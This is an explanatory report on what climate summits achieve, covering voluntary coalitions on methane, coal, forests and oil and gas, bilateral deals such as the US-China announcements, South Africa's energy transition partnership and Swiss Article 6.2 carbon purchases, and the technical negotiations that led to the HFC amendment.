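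Climate Action Tracker's *Glasgow sectoral initiatives currently close the 2030 emissions gap by 9%* (2021) made the same adjustment for the main Glasgow pledges on methane, coal, transport and forests. It estimated that they would cut emissions by the equivalent of 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year beyond national plans, or 9% of the gap between government targets for 2030 and a path to 1.5°C. Kuramochi, Chan and colleagues' *Global Climate Action 2022* (2022) estimated that 12 Glasgow initiatives would cut about 5 billion tonnes from a gap of 15 billion. It included more sectors and assumed that signatories would follow a 1.5°C path in energy and industry. Universal membership would have raised the total to 11 billion. Four of the 12 initiatives aimed at the same cuts in the power sector, which the report counted only once.

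New pledges often repeat existing commitments. Climate Action Tracker (2023) found that the cooling pledge made at COP28 in Dubai overlapped heavily with national plans and with the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 treaty change that limits the gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners.

This kind of accounting can also understate what pledges achieve. Governments often fail to carry out their national plans, so a pledge that helps them do so is useful. Yet it gets no credit if the baseline assumes that every plan succeeds.

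### Coal: who joined, and what they had to give up

The UK and Canada launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance at COP23 in Bonn in 2017, with 27 national, state and city governments as founding members. Members commit to building no new coal plants without carbon capture and to closing their existing ones. The deadline for closures is 2030 in the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 2040 elsewhere. This commitment is more specific than the methane pledge because each government can meet or miss it on its own.

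Countries that burn little coal can also promise to phase it out much more easily. Hoppe and Scheewel (2026), in *Powering Past Coal Alliance*, found that the 65 national governments now in the alliance account for just 11% of the world's coal power, and that members tended to have well-functioning governments and a low share of coal when the alliance began. China and India are not members. An early study they cite estimated that members' promises to retire plants early would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2019 and 2050. That is about two months of current emissions from coal power worldwide. The estimate was low partly because many of the plants were already old.

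On average, members have since cut coal's share of their electricity faster than non-members, but members were the countries that would have found this easiest anyway. Germany joined in 2019, months after a domestic commission had proposed closing its coal plants by 2038. That date is later than the alliance's 2030 deadline, and membership did not bring it forward.

Morocco is better evidence for the alliance. When it joined at COP28, coal supplied over 60% of its electricity and the country had no date for phasing it out. Two years later, Morocco promised to phase out coal by 2040 if it received enough international support. Hoppe and Scheewel report that experts credit its membership for the date. By contrast, Norway and New Zealand, which burn little or no coal for power, don't mention a phase-out in their latest climate plans.

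Recent members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance also vary in how much they rely on coal. The alliance's *Supporting countries through the coal transition* announces the entry of South Korea, which still depends heavily on coal, and Bahrain, which generates its electricity from gas. At COP29 in Baku, 25 countries and the EU made a separate pledge to put no new unabated coal power in their next national climate plans. Bloomberg's *Group of Nations Make COP29 Pledge on No New Unabated Coal Power* (2024) noted that China, India and the United States had not joined.

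### Forests: nearly everyone joined

The Glasgow declaration on forests had the opposite membership problem. Its signatories hold about 90% of the world's forests and include Brazil, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. They promised to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030. Twelve donors offered $12 billion for 2021 to 2025, according to the British government's page on the *World leaders summit on 'Action on forests and land use'*.

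Mongabay's *How do the U.N. forest declarations compare?* (2021) reports that 39 countries had already pledged in New York in 2014 to halve deforestation by 2020 and end it by 2030. Deforestation had not halved by 2020, and the Glasgow declaration kept the 2030 date with many more signatories.

The world permanently lost nearly 8.1 million hectares of forest in 2024, roughly the area of Austria, according to an annual assessment by researchers and campaign groups quoted by Common Dreams. Euronews (2025) reports from the same assessment that the loss was greater than in 2021 and 63% off the path to the 2030 goal. *Glasgow Declaration on Forests and Land-use* (Hoppe and Scheewel, 2026) describes deforestation as unchanged since 2021. Annual figures vary, partly because of fires and differences in method, so it is fair to read both accounts as showing no improvement.

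The global total combines very different national results. Several signatories have cut deforestation substantially and fewer have let it grow, while deforestation has changed little in non-signatories. National politics seems to explain these differences better than the declaration does. For example, Colombia's president announced at the signing that 30% of the country's land would be protected by 2023. That did not happen, but deforestation fell significantly under the president who took office in 2022.

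Governments also disagree about what they signed. After Glasgow, an Indonesian official called a complete stop to deforestation "unfair" and said the country would aim for no net loss, which allows clearing in one place if trees grow in another. Climate Focus's *Closing the Forest Ambition Gap* found only one national climate plan that explicitly commits to zero deforestation by 2030.

It is hard to estimate how much even a successful pledge would reduce emissions. One study in Hoppe and Scheewel's list estimates that signatories could cut emissions by about 1.07 billion tonnes a year by 2030, and another puts the figure at 0.03 billion. The studies use different baselines, and the lower figure accounts for farmers who clear land elsewhere when one area is protected.

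### The oil and gas companies' charter

At COP28 in 2023, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia launched the Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter with 50 companies, most of them state-owned. The companies promised to end routine flaring (burning off unwanted gas) and bring methane emissions from production close to zero by 2030, and to reach net-zero emissions from their own operations by 2050. The charter does not cover the far larger emissions from customers burning the fuel.

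According to the UNEP report, the charter and a separate methane reporting programme now cover 40 to 45% of global oil and gas output. This measures membership, and the available emissions data are less encouraging. The IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* estimates that oil, gas and coal operations released 124 million tonnes of methane in 2025, while output of all three reached record highs. The total includes coal mines and companies outside the charter, so it cannot show how members performed. However, many methane cuts would pay for themselves, because companies can sell the gas they capture. If profit has not been enough to get companies to make these cuts, a voluntary charter may not be either.

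### What larger samples show

These four cases are among the best known, and obscure initiatives may do worse. Kuramochi and colleagues drew on a database of 601 international climate initiatives launched since 2013, including those with only companies, cities or other non-state members. They checked whether each initiative had produced anything that fit its purpose, such as training sessions if it aimed to train people or solar plants if it aimed to build them. About 60% had produced nothing relevant.

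That is a lenient test, since a training session doesn't by itself cut emissions. The result may be slightly unfair to recent initiatives, which had little time and worked through the pandemic. But the newest ones were also designed less well. Of the 36 initiatives on cutting emissions launched in 2021, only 25% had arrangements for monitoring, compared with 51% of older ones.

Manimaran, Prasad and Sharma (2025), in *Ten Years of Paris Agreement*, looked only at initiatives in which national governments play a leading part. They assessed 203, launched between COP21 in 2015 and COP29 in 2024, using official portals and the initiatives' own websites:

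| Status | Share of the 203 initiatives |
|---|---|
| Achieved their stated goals | about 5% |
| Regular updates on progress | 39% |
| Some activity, but sporadic updates | 32% |
| Stalled, inactive or silent since the announcement | over 20% |

Many of the goals have dates that are still years away, so the 95% of initiatives that have not met theirs have not necessarily failed. Regular updates show that someone is still working on an initiative, but not that emissions are falling. The 53% with no clearly defined target are more worrying, because nobody will be able to tell whether they succeeded. Only 28% had a budget.

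Initiatives with targets, staff, monitoring and money made better progress. Governments can easily require these before they let an initiative launch at a summit, as Kuramochi and colleagues recommend. The correlation may overstate the benefit, though, because the sponsors who hire staff for an initiative are also the ones who are serious about it.

Summit hosts have unusual influence. Manimaran and colleagues found that COP presidencies attract over one and a half times as many countries to their initiatives as other sponsors do. The UK led 33 of these initiatives and the United Arab Emirates led 18. But this advantage also gives each new host a reason to launch its own pledge instead of looking after the previous host's.

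*Staying on track* (2026) had a more hopeful result. It modelled what would happen if the world met the goals of the main COP initiatives, and found that emissions in most of the sectors would broadly match a 2°C path until 2030 but exceed it afterwards. So the goals are fairly ambitious for this decade, and the initiatives' main weaknesses are membership and delivery.

### Belém and Antalya

COP30 in November 2025 relied heavily on voluntary coalitions. According to *After COP30, What's Next for the UNFCCC?* (2026) by C2ES, an American think tank, the conference's Brazilian president expected these coalitions to become increasingly important for carrying out climate policy, while consensus decisions would continue to set the general direction. C2ES calls this arrangement "two-tier multilateralism".

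Brazil's largest project was the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, an investment fund. The fund borrows from governments and private investors and buys bonds that pay more interest than it owes its lenders. It uses the difference to pay tropical countries about $4 a year for each hectare of forest still standing, and deducts money for forest they lose. The plan called for $25 billion from governments and $100 billion from investors, but governments had promised only about $6.7 billion by the end of COP30. Norway offered $3 billion of that on the condition that others contributed enough.

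Unlike the Glasgow declaration, the fund gives countries a direct reason to act. It deliberately pays for remote forest that nobody was about to cut down as well as for threatened forest, so its additionality is low. The argument for this design is that rewarding only reductions in deforestation gives nothing to countries that protected their forests all along.

Brazil, the EU and China also helped found a coalition on carbon markets, in which companies must hold permits for their emissions and can trade them. Its members want compatible rules and common methods for measuring emissions, so that their markets can eventually connect. China joined this coalition but not the methane and coal pledges, perhaps because it already had a national carbon market and the coalition did not require an emissions cut.

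More than 80 countries at Belém wanted a road map for moving away from fossil fuels, but the adopted text did not include one. Colombia and the Netherlands responded by organising a separate conference for willing governments in Santa Marta in April 2026. *Climate's coalition of the willing* (Farand, 2026) describes the resulting group as a welcome move while the United States retreats from climate action. By November the EU was citing the "Santa Marta process" in the formal talks. Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that the EU wanted the COP31 decision to reflect the momentum of that process. The final draft did not, so the coalition had given its members something to cite but had not persuaded the governments that disagreed with them.

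The electrification pledge launched before COP31 in Antalya is too new to have results, but its recruitment shows that signatory counts can be hard to interpret. Bloomberg's *Global electrification push stalls at COP31 amid opposition from nations* reported support from just over 30 governments midway through the summit. Four days later the count was 75. The EU joined in between, which could explain much of the rise if the organisers counted its 27 member states separately. allAfrica's *COP31 Ends Without Global Climate Agreement* (2026) gives a final count of more than 90, while other reports give roughly 80.

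India refused to sign. allAfrica's *Africa's Struggle for Electricity Puts COP31 Energy Goal to the Test* quotes Ajay Mathur, a former Indian energy official, who objects that a single worldwide goal "makes no sense unless it is translated into a national target". The experience with methane supports his objection. Regions also start from very different levels, with electricity supplying about a quarter of Europe's energy but only 12% of Africa's. African negotiators want financial support that does not add to their countries' debts.

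Smaller groups announced other pledges at Antalya. Centrum.cz's *Klimatická konference COP31 ztroskotala. Shodu ve třech oblastech ale přece jen přinesla* lists a plan to increase the world's geothermal energy supply twelvefold by 2050, a compact on buildings backed by 24 countries, and a pledge to cut emissions of sulphur hexafluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas used in electrical equipment. The buildings compact sets a target of cutting energy use per square metre by 25% by 2035. But if total floor area grew by more than a third in that time, the members could meet the target and still use more energy than before.

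## What bilateral climate deals have come out of summits?

Bilateral deals can be more specific than coalition pledges, but governments usually start work on them months before a summit, so the summit's contribution is often unclear. A summit may lead governments to make a deal they would not otherwise have made, or change the timing of one they would have made anyway. It may also just give them an occasion to announce a deal they would have reached on the same terms at about the same time.

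Summits seldom cause a deal outright, but the 2009 Copenhagen summit (COP15) did. In *Todd Stern* (2019), an episode of the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast, Stern, who was the chief American climate negotiator at the time of the summit, recalls that Barack Obama walked unannounced into a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Within about an hour, China accepted some international review of developing countries' emissions reports, which it had always refused. It is hard to see how embassies could have arranged that. The full conference took note of the resulting Copenhagen Accord but did not adopt it.

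### Beijing, 2014

Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced their countries' next emissions targets on 12 November 2014, the day after the APEC leaders' meeting in Beijing ended. Early that year, a member of Stern's team had suggested a joint announcement when the two presidents met for APEC, and Stern raised the idea with Xie Zhenhua, China's lead climate negotiator.

Goodell's *How a deal was sealed* describes the nine months of secret talks that followed. In July, Chinese officials said a deal might be possible, but not until 2015. Obama wrote to Xi in September about what they could announce at APEC. Later that month a Chinese vice-premier, in New York for a UN climate summit, told Obama Xi had decided to go ahead and wanted to do it in Beijing around the time of APEC. China offered no numbers until the last week of October, and Obama set off for Beijing without a finished text. The day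 before the summit began, China agreed to publish a goal for non-fossil energy, which it had been reluctant to do, and to try to reach its emissions peak early. In return, the text kept a distinction between developed and developing countries.

The APEC summit therefore set the deal's timing, probably bringing it forward from 2015. The deadline may also have improved the terms, because China was hosting and wanted something big to announce. It did not change the most important number, the year China's emissions would peak. The Americans wanted a peak before 2030, but the Communist Party's top leadership had already approved 2030 and would not change it. Goodell relies heavily on Stern and on John Podesta, Obama's climate adviser, who both had an interest in showing that their persistence had worked.

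In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the United States said it "intends" to cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China said it "intends" to have its carbon dioxide emissions peak around 2030 and to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. According to the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* (2014), the American target meant cutting emissions by 2.3–2.8% a year after 2020, about double the earlier pace. China would need 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new zero-emission capacity, more than all its coal plants had at the time. Neither government made its target conditional on the other's, although Stern recalls that each had to be comfortable with the other's offer before the presidents would appear together.

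A phrase that China and the United States agreed on in Beijing stayed in use long afterwards. The 1992 climate convention divides countries into developed and developing, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave emissions targets only to developed ones. China wanted to keep that division, while the United States would not join another treaty based on it. They agreed that the coming Paris agreement should reflect the convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and added "in light of different national circumstances". The addition keeps the distinction but implies that a country's duties can change as it grows richer.

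The same dispute came up a month later at COP20 in Lima. C2ES's *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Lima* (2014) says the compromise there echoed the Beijing text. Third World Network's *Lima Update No. 26* (2014), from a group sympathetic to developing countries, calls the two wordings the same. The official decision (UNFCCC, 2014) repeats almost the whole sentence from Beijing. The formula also appears in the preamble and Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, with only the word "the" added before "light".

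In NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)*, Stern calls the announcement the single most important event in pushing the Paris Agreement forward, and points out that more than 180 countries had put forward targets before arriving in Paris. Many would surely have done so anyway, because a 2013 COP decision had already invited them to. C2ES also notes that the Lima talks opened with momentum but quickly bogged down. The borrowed sentence is better evidence of the announcement's influence than the general mood is, because it settled a specific argument and anyone can compare the texts.

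### Glasgow and Sunnylands

On 10 November 2021, two days before the scheduled close of COP26, the United States and China issued a joint declaration in Glasgow. Xie said they had worked on it for ten months, according to E&E News' *U.S. and China announce climate deal*. He also met John Kerry, by then the American climate envoy, almost every day during the conference, according to The New York Times' *China and U.S., at Odds on Many Issues* (2021). The newspaper found the content of the declaration less remarkable than the fact that two governments on such bad terms had agreed at all. *Understanding the U.S.-China Climate Declaration* (Wang and Woodroofe, 2021) calls the declaration a critical outcome of Glasgow in its own right.

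Much of the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021) repeated existing policy. The United States restated its goal of carbon-free electricity by 2035, and China restated Xi's April promise to phase down coal use between 2026 and 2030. The newer parts included China's national methane plan and a bilateral working group. Both governments also said they would submit 2035 climate targets in 2025 and work together to finish the rules for carbon trading at COP26 in Glasgow. Countries did finish those rules there, and encouraged everyone to submit 2035 targets in 2025.

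The parts of the declaration about COP26's own agenda probably exist because of the conference, since they would have had little purpose without it. For the rest, the conference mostly determined when the declaration was announced and gave it an audience.

The term "phase down" also spread from a bilateral declaration to COP texts. Many blamed India for the late switch to "phasedown" in the final COP26 text, but Indian officials told The Hindu that the term came from the American and Chinese declaration and that the chair had asked India to introduce it. Energy Connects' *India's Last-Minute Coal Defense at COP26 Hid Role of China, U.S* reports that the United States had signalled before the final session that it would accept the wording. These accounts rest on unnamed officials, and the Indian officials were defending themselves, but the declaration did precede the COP26 text, which supports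 their accounts. The declaration's promise covered only China's own coal use, whereas the COP26 decision applied the term to the whole world. Negotiators used it again at COP28 in 2023, where they rejected a draft that called for "rapidly phasing down" coal, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

The third statement is named after Sunnylands, the California estate where Kerry and Xie met from 4 to 7 November 2023, after four days together in Beijing in July. The governments published it a week after the California talks. Li's *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement* notes that this was a day before Xi met Joe Biden around the APEC summit and less than three weeks before COP28. APEC seems to have been only an occasion to publicize the statement, because the envoys had already negotiated it and would have wanted it out before COP28 anyway.

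COP28 influenced the content of the United States and China's *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2023). In it, the two governments listed what they thought the main COP28 decision should contain, including "signals" on renewable energy and on coal, oil and gas. They backed efforts to triple the world's renewable capacity by 2030. They also promised that their own 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, and said COP28 should encourage other countries to do the same.

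The COP28 Presidency's *The UAE Consensus* lists the tripling goal and the encouragement of economy-wide targets among the results. But the G20 had already endorsed the tripling goal in September, so the idea did not start at Sunnylands. The bilateral text also lacks the best-known words of the COP28 decision, "transitioning away from fossil fuels". Its nearest passage covers only renewables replacing coal, oil and gas in electricity generation. The statement was probably most useful because it showed the other delegations, before the talks began, that China and the United States would both accept some mention of fossil fuels.

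### What outlasted the changes in Washington

David Victor, a political scientist, told Goodell in 2014 that it was not yet clear whether the Beijing deal was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement". Obama's main policy for meeting the target, a rule on power plants, never took effect. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement, Joe Biden rejoined it, and Trump withdrew again after returning to office in 2025. In 2026 he also moved to leave the underlying climate convention. ABC Color's *Presidencia de COP31 defiende rol constructivo de China* (2026) reports that the United States had no delegation at COP31.

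American emissions in 2025 were about a fifth below their 2005 level, short of the 26% cut the US promised in Beijing. China has done better on its targets. Non-fossil sources already supplied nearly 20% of its energy in 2024, and Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026) cites an IEA projection that its energy emissions will peak before 2030. China's industrial policy contributed a lot to these results, and it might well have achieved them without a deal.

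The promises about 2035 are a better test, because they called for a kind of target that China had never set, one covering the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. In December 2024 Biden's government published a target of cutting American emissions by 61–66% from 2005 levels, which its successor has abandoned. China submitted its target in 2025, after the United States had announced that it was leaving the Paris Agreement. The target has the promised coverage, but the cut is only 7–10% below peak emissions, which most analysts consider too small for the agreement's temperature goals. China thus kept to the agreed form without American pressure, but fell short of the ambition that the two governments had described at Sunnylands.

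Official climate cooperation between the United States and China has largely stopped. Stern had expected this, and hoped that American states, Chinese provinces and non-government experts would continue some of it. The two governments' recent energy deals concern fossil fuels. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House said China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two countries had made a climate deal at APEC in 2014, but on the margins of the 2026 summit in Shenzhen, on 19 November, they and Russia agreed to increase supplies of refined oil products. Carbon Brief notes that the declaration included no specifics or timelines.

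### Donor money for moving away from coal

South Africa gets most of its electricity from old coal plants. At COP26, France, Germany, the UK, the United States and the EU promised the country $8.5 billion over three to five years to help it move to cleaner power. They called the deal a Just Energy Transition Partnership, with "just" referring to support for coal workers and their communities.

COP26 dated this deal. Eskom, South Africa's state power company, had been seeking such money for months, and the donors' envoys had visited the country in September. The UK, as host, also wanted a success to announce. But the governments had settled little beyond the total. South Africa published its investment plan a year later, just before COP27, and only then did it become clear what the $8.5 billion consisted of:

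| Form of support | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | $0.3 billion | 4% |
| Loans on better terms than the market offers | $5.3 billion | 63% |
| Commercial loans | $1.5 billion | 18% |
| Guarantees | $1.3 billion | 15% |

South Africa would therefore have to repay most of the money. With a guarantee, the donor pays only if the borrower defaults. Its promise to cover the lender's losses allows the lender to lend more. Bloomberg's *UK Extends $1 Billion Climate-Pact Guarantee to South Africa* (2026) reports that a British guarantee was due to lapse at the end of 2025, and that extending it saved a $400 million loan for municipal services. The whole package was also small compared with the roughly $98 billion that South Africa estimated it needed over five years.

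Later pledges raised the total committed since 2021 to almost $14 billion, according to *Unprepared projects hold back climate finance* (Molelekwa, 2026), which found that some partners had barely begun to pay out money. Germany is well ahead of those partners. Its envoy told Creamer (2026), in *Germany reaffirms €2.68bn commitment to South Africa's Just Energy Transition*, that it had paid out more than €1.4 billion of a pledge that had grown from €986 million to €2.68 billion. The French development agency, AFD, says an instalment due in 2026 should bring French loans to €700 million of a promised €1 billion.

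Germany and France have disbursed money faster partly because they use policy-based loans. The lender pays these to the national treasury once the government has adopted agreed reforms, such as opening the electricity market, and does not have to wait for a particular solar farm or power line. Disbursement can therefore be high while little new equipment is being built. By contrast, the UK government's *IPG Spending Progress Update November 2024* (2024) reported that most of the unspent money was in loans to the South African government that depended on having projects ready for investment.

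The United States withdrew in March 2025 and took back about $1 billion, nearly all of it potential commercial investment rather than grants. The other donors had already added more than that. The partnership survived, which suggests an advantage of having several donors, since a bilateral deal would have ended when the United States left.

The partnership has had little visible effect on coal plants. Eskom closed its Komati plant in October 2022, but had planned to do so before the partnership existed. Oxpeckers' *The status of SA's energy transition financing* reports that $2.6 billion of the original total was to come through a multilateral fund's programme for retiring coal plants early. However, South Africa was suffering severe power cuts, and Eskom postponed the closure of three more plants to 2030. The donors could hardly insist on closures that would have made the power cuts worse.

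Indonesia and Vietnam reached similar deals in late 2022. Indonesia announced its $20 billion deal at the G20 summit it hosted in Bali. Vietnam's, for $15.5 billion, followed a month later at a summit of European and Southeast Asian leaders in Brussels. Both relied on private banks for about half the money, which made the totals larger but less certain. The United States left both deals in 2025. Vietnam agreed to limit its coal capacity to about 30 gigawatts, down from a planned 37, and wrote a similar figure into its national power plan in 2023. Its planners had already been cutting coal from drafts of that plan, so the deal may have mainly confirmed an existing decision. Indonesia chose the Cirebon-1 plant for early closure but dropped the idea in late 2025.

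### A Swiss deal to buy emissions cuts

Article 6.2 of the Paris Agreement allows one country to pay for emissions cuts in another and count them towards its own target. Switzerland has used it more than most. Its first completed purchase, from Thailand, shows how a deal works:

1. The two governments sign a treaty, as Switzerland and Thailand did in 2022. Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Bilateral climate agreements* explains that these treaties set the conditions for recognising a transfer and give private buyers and sellers a legal basis for their contracts.
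2. A buyer and a seller agree on a project. The buyer here is the KliK Foundation, which acts for Swiss fuel importers that must by law offset part of their emissions. The seller, Energy Absolute, puts electric buses on Bangkok's private routes in place of ones with combustion engines.
3. Both governments authorise the project. Under the treaty, each issues a public statement that commits it to recognise the transfer once the seller has met all the requirements.
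4. The buses run, the operator calculates how much carbon dioxide they have saved, and an independent auditor checks the result. Each tonne saved becomes one credit, known as an internationally transferred mitigation outcome.
5. The governments approve the results, and the credits enter the Swiss registry. The first transfer, in December 2023, covered 1,916 tonnes, according to S&P Global's *Switzerland, Thailand conclude first Article 6.2 deal* (2024). The KliK Foundation (2026) announced 57,327 more in September 2026, for the buses' operation in 2025.
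6. Both countries correct their emissions accounts.

The correction, called a corresponding adjustment, prevents double counting. Suppose that after the new buses arrive Thailand emits 300 million tonnes and Switzerland 40 million, a true total of 340 million, and that Thailand sells 1 million tonnes of savings. If only Switzerland changed its accounts, it would report 39 million and Thailand 300 million, and the total would be 1 million too low. Thailand must therefore add the tonnes it sold, and report 301 million. In general, if the seller emits *A*, the buyer emits *B* and they trade *q* tonnes, the adjusted accounts still sum to the real emissions:

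(*A* + *q*) + (*B* − *q*) = *A* + *B*

The KliK Foundation cancels 2% of the Bangkok credits so that nobody can use them. Switzerland can count about 56,180 of the 57,327 credits issued for 2025.

The adjustment makes the accounts consistent, but it cannot show whether the buses would have been introduced anyway. KliK Foundation's *New ITMO issuances for NDC use from Bangkok E-Bus Programme* states that the carbon revenue makes the programme financially viable. Swiss development charities have disputed this. If they are right, Switzerland is emitting more in exchange for savings that Thailand would have made without payment. World emissions then rise unless Thailand makes further cuts to replace the ones it sold, which it has no need to do if its own target is easy to meet. A host country with a demanding target that sells its cheapest cuts has to meet the target with more expensive ones.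 The German development agency GIZ (2025) advises host governments to negotiate for clear approval procedures and to keep control over what they sell.

Summits did not cause the bilateral treaties and had little effect on their timing, but the rules negotiated there made the treaties usable. Switzerland signed one with Ghana in November 2020, when the pandemic had postponed COP26 and left no COP that year at which to announce it. Two governments cannot create a valid credit by themselves, because their climate targets are promises to all the other parties, which have to accept the accounting. A seller could also sell the same tonne to a second buyer, and without common reporting the first might never find out. The Paris Agreement set the principle for this accounting, and COP26 added the detailed rules that the United States and China had promised to help finish. In a draft report, the Swiss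 Federal Office for the Environment ties its bilateral agreements and its accounting adjustments to those rules.

In its *Article 6 assessment* (2026), Climate Action Tracker counts 17 Swiss agreements and estimates that purchases abroad could provide a third of the country's 2030 target, or about 30 million tonnes over the decade. It considers this an irresponsible use of Article 6 because Switzerland's target for cuts at home is too weak for a 1.5°C path. It also warns that Article 6.2 has few safeguards, although Switzerland has added some of its own. Swissinfo reports that four other buyers, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden, have joined Switzerland in an alliance with five host countries, including Ghana, Peru and Chile. The amounts traded are still tiny. Including 49,717 credits for 2023 and 2024, the Bangkok buses have supplied about 109,000 tonnes, or 0.4% of what Switzerland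 may need.

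## What do technical working groups add to a summit?

After the Paris Agreement, governments took six years to write the accounting rules behind Switzerland's carbon purchases, and failed to finish them at the COPs of 2018 and 2019. Ministers attend a COP for only a few days, and few of them know how a carbon registry works, so they leave most of the work on such rules to technical working groups.

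### From mandate to decision

The work usually starts with a mandate, a passage in a summit text that sets the group a question and sometimes a deadline. The group then collects proposals, asks for studies and drafts a text. Legal Response International (2025), a charity that gives delegates legal advice, lists some of the tools. A "non-paper" is an unofficial document in which a government can suggest a compromise without committing itself. In the draft, negotiators set out alternatives as options and put square brackets around words they still dispute. Ideally, the draft reaches ministers with few brackets and clear options.

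A working group can only make recommendations, so governments can explore ideas there at little risk. But its work is easy to lose. If a group in the UN climate talks runs out of time, its members can agree to resume from a particular draft at the next session. If they can't agree on that, negotiators have to start over.

### Who may attend the UN climate talks

Two permanent subsidiary bodies do much of the preparation for the COP. One advises on science and technology and the other on implementation. Both are open to every party and meet twice a year, in Bonn around June and alongside the COP. The COP also sets up temporary "ad hoc" groups for particular negotiations, as well as small expert committees whose members serve fixed terms.

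During a session, delegates negotiate in several kinds of meeting. UNFCCC (2025), a guide for the people who chair them, sets out who may attend:

| Meeting | Purpose | Governments | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary | Statements and formal adoption | All | Yes, along with journalists |
| Contact group | Negotiating one agenda item | All | Yes, unless a third of the parties present object or the chair closes the meeting |
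| Informal consultations | The same, with equal status | All | Usually, but any one government can object |
| "Informal informals" | Solving one problem or drafting one passage | Usually by invitation | No |
| Friends of the Chair | The most sensitive disputes | A few, chosen by the chair | No |
| Bilateral meeting | Private bargaining or clarifying positions | Two, or one and the chair | No |

Observers here are mostly organisations that the UN has admitted, such as charities, business associations and research institutes. The UNFCCC's *How to engage without observer status* makes clear that members of the public cannot simply turn up.

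Delegates can try out a concession more safely in a small meeting, since neither the press nor most of their rivals will hear it. But excluded governments may distrust the result, so chairs must report it to the larger group, where any government can still object. Small delegations are at a disadvantage even in the open meetings, because many run at the same time and contact groups work only in English.

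### HFCs: a request from two presidents

Refrigerators and air conditioners circulate a cooling gas, some of which leaks. Older models used CFCs, which destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to control them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Manufacturers moved to the less harmful HCFCs and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs do not damage ozone, but many trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed that the protocol control HFCs too. India and some other developing countries argued that greenhouse gases belonged under the climate convention, and for six years the parties could not agree even to form a contact group.

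Barack Obama and Xi Jinping took up the problem at Sunnylands on 8 June 2013. The White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down of HFCs* (2013) announced that they would use the protocol's expertise and institutions, and estimated that a worldwide phase-down could avoid emissions equivalent to about 90 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. They met again that September on the margins of the G20 summit in St Petersburg. The White House's *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs* (2013) reports that they agreed to seek a contact group, open to all parties, to consider money, technology, safety and a possible amendment. The G20 leaders also backed action on HFCs in their declaration.

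Countries took more than two years to set up the contact group. India had joined the G20 declaration but still resisted any explicit discussion of HFCs under the protocol. Down To Earth describes delegates raising the subject in groups meant for other topics. At a later meeting, according to Down To Earth's *No consensus on HFCs at Montreal Protocol meet*, China's delegates let other countries object to the contact group and then reminded everyone that decisions needed consensus.

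The deadlock eased in 2015. By November there were four rival amendment proposals, which the Climate and Clean Air Coalition attributes to the three North American countries, the EU, a group of island states and India itself. The presidents' agreement probably helped, because it committed China in principle, but India's change of position mattered at least as much.

### Dubai: a date and a promise of money

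Negotiators settled the group's mandate in Dubai in October 2015, two days before the parties' annual meeting opened there. They built it around eight issues, according to the *Summary report, 29–30 October 2015* (2015) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. The group had to deal with developing countries' concerns before discussing any amendment.

Those concerns were mostly about money. Some companies in developing countries had invested heavily in HFC equipment to get rid of HCFCs, and foreign governments were now asking them to replace it. The protocol's Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' extra costs, but some recipients thought it had paid too little and attached too many conditions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–5 November 2015* (2015) recounts that they aired these complaints at length, until even some on their own side wanted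 to move on to solutions. Developed countries then offered to let companies that had already converted once get money to convert again, and to let each developing country choose which industries to change first.

One developing country still held out, and it agreed only after about 15 hours of informal talks and a series of concessions. The treaty allowed a two-thirds vote, but the parties preferred to keep their tradition of consensus.

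The result, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVII/1*, committed the parties to work towards "an HFC amendment in 2016". It also recorded that developed countries would pay extra into the fund if developing countries took on obligations. The parties budgeted for two more meetings in 2016, a five-day working session and a three-day extraordinary meeting.

### What the experts settled

The protocol has a standing Technology and Economic Assessment Panel of specialists whom governments nominate. The panel reported on which substitutes were available for each use. Some uses, such as certain medical inhalers, had no good replacement. According to UNEP, governments chose a phase-down over a complete phase-out because some use would still be needed.

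Air conditioning in very hot countries was another problem. Negotiators agreed to exempt these countries where no suitable alternative exists. A country qualifies if, over ten consecutive years, it averages at least two months a year with a peak monthly average temperature above 35°C. The panel regularly reviews the substitutes, so the exemption need not be permanent.

In July 2016 the parties asked the panel to compare the four proposals. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) gives its estimates up to 2050, with the benefits in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

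| Proposal | Benefit from developed countries | Benefit from developing countries | Cost to the Multilateral Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American | 10.7 | 75.9 | $3.4–5.3 billion |
| Island states | 12.5 | 74.9 | $4.6–7.0 billion |
| EU | 11.5 | 53.3 | $5.6–8.5 billion |
| India | 10.0 | 26.1 | $9.3–14.2 billion |

The proposals hardly differed on what developed countries should do. In developing countries, India's later timetable would have achieved about a third of the North American proposal's benefit at nearly three times the cost to the fund. The fund would have paid roughly 36–54 cents a tonne under India's proposal, compared with 5–7 cents under the North American one, probably because a later start lets more factories install HFC equipment that the fund must then pay to replace.

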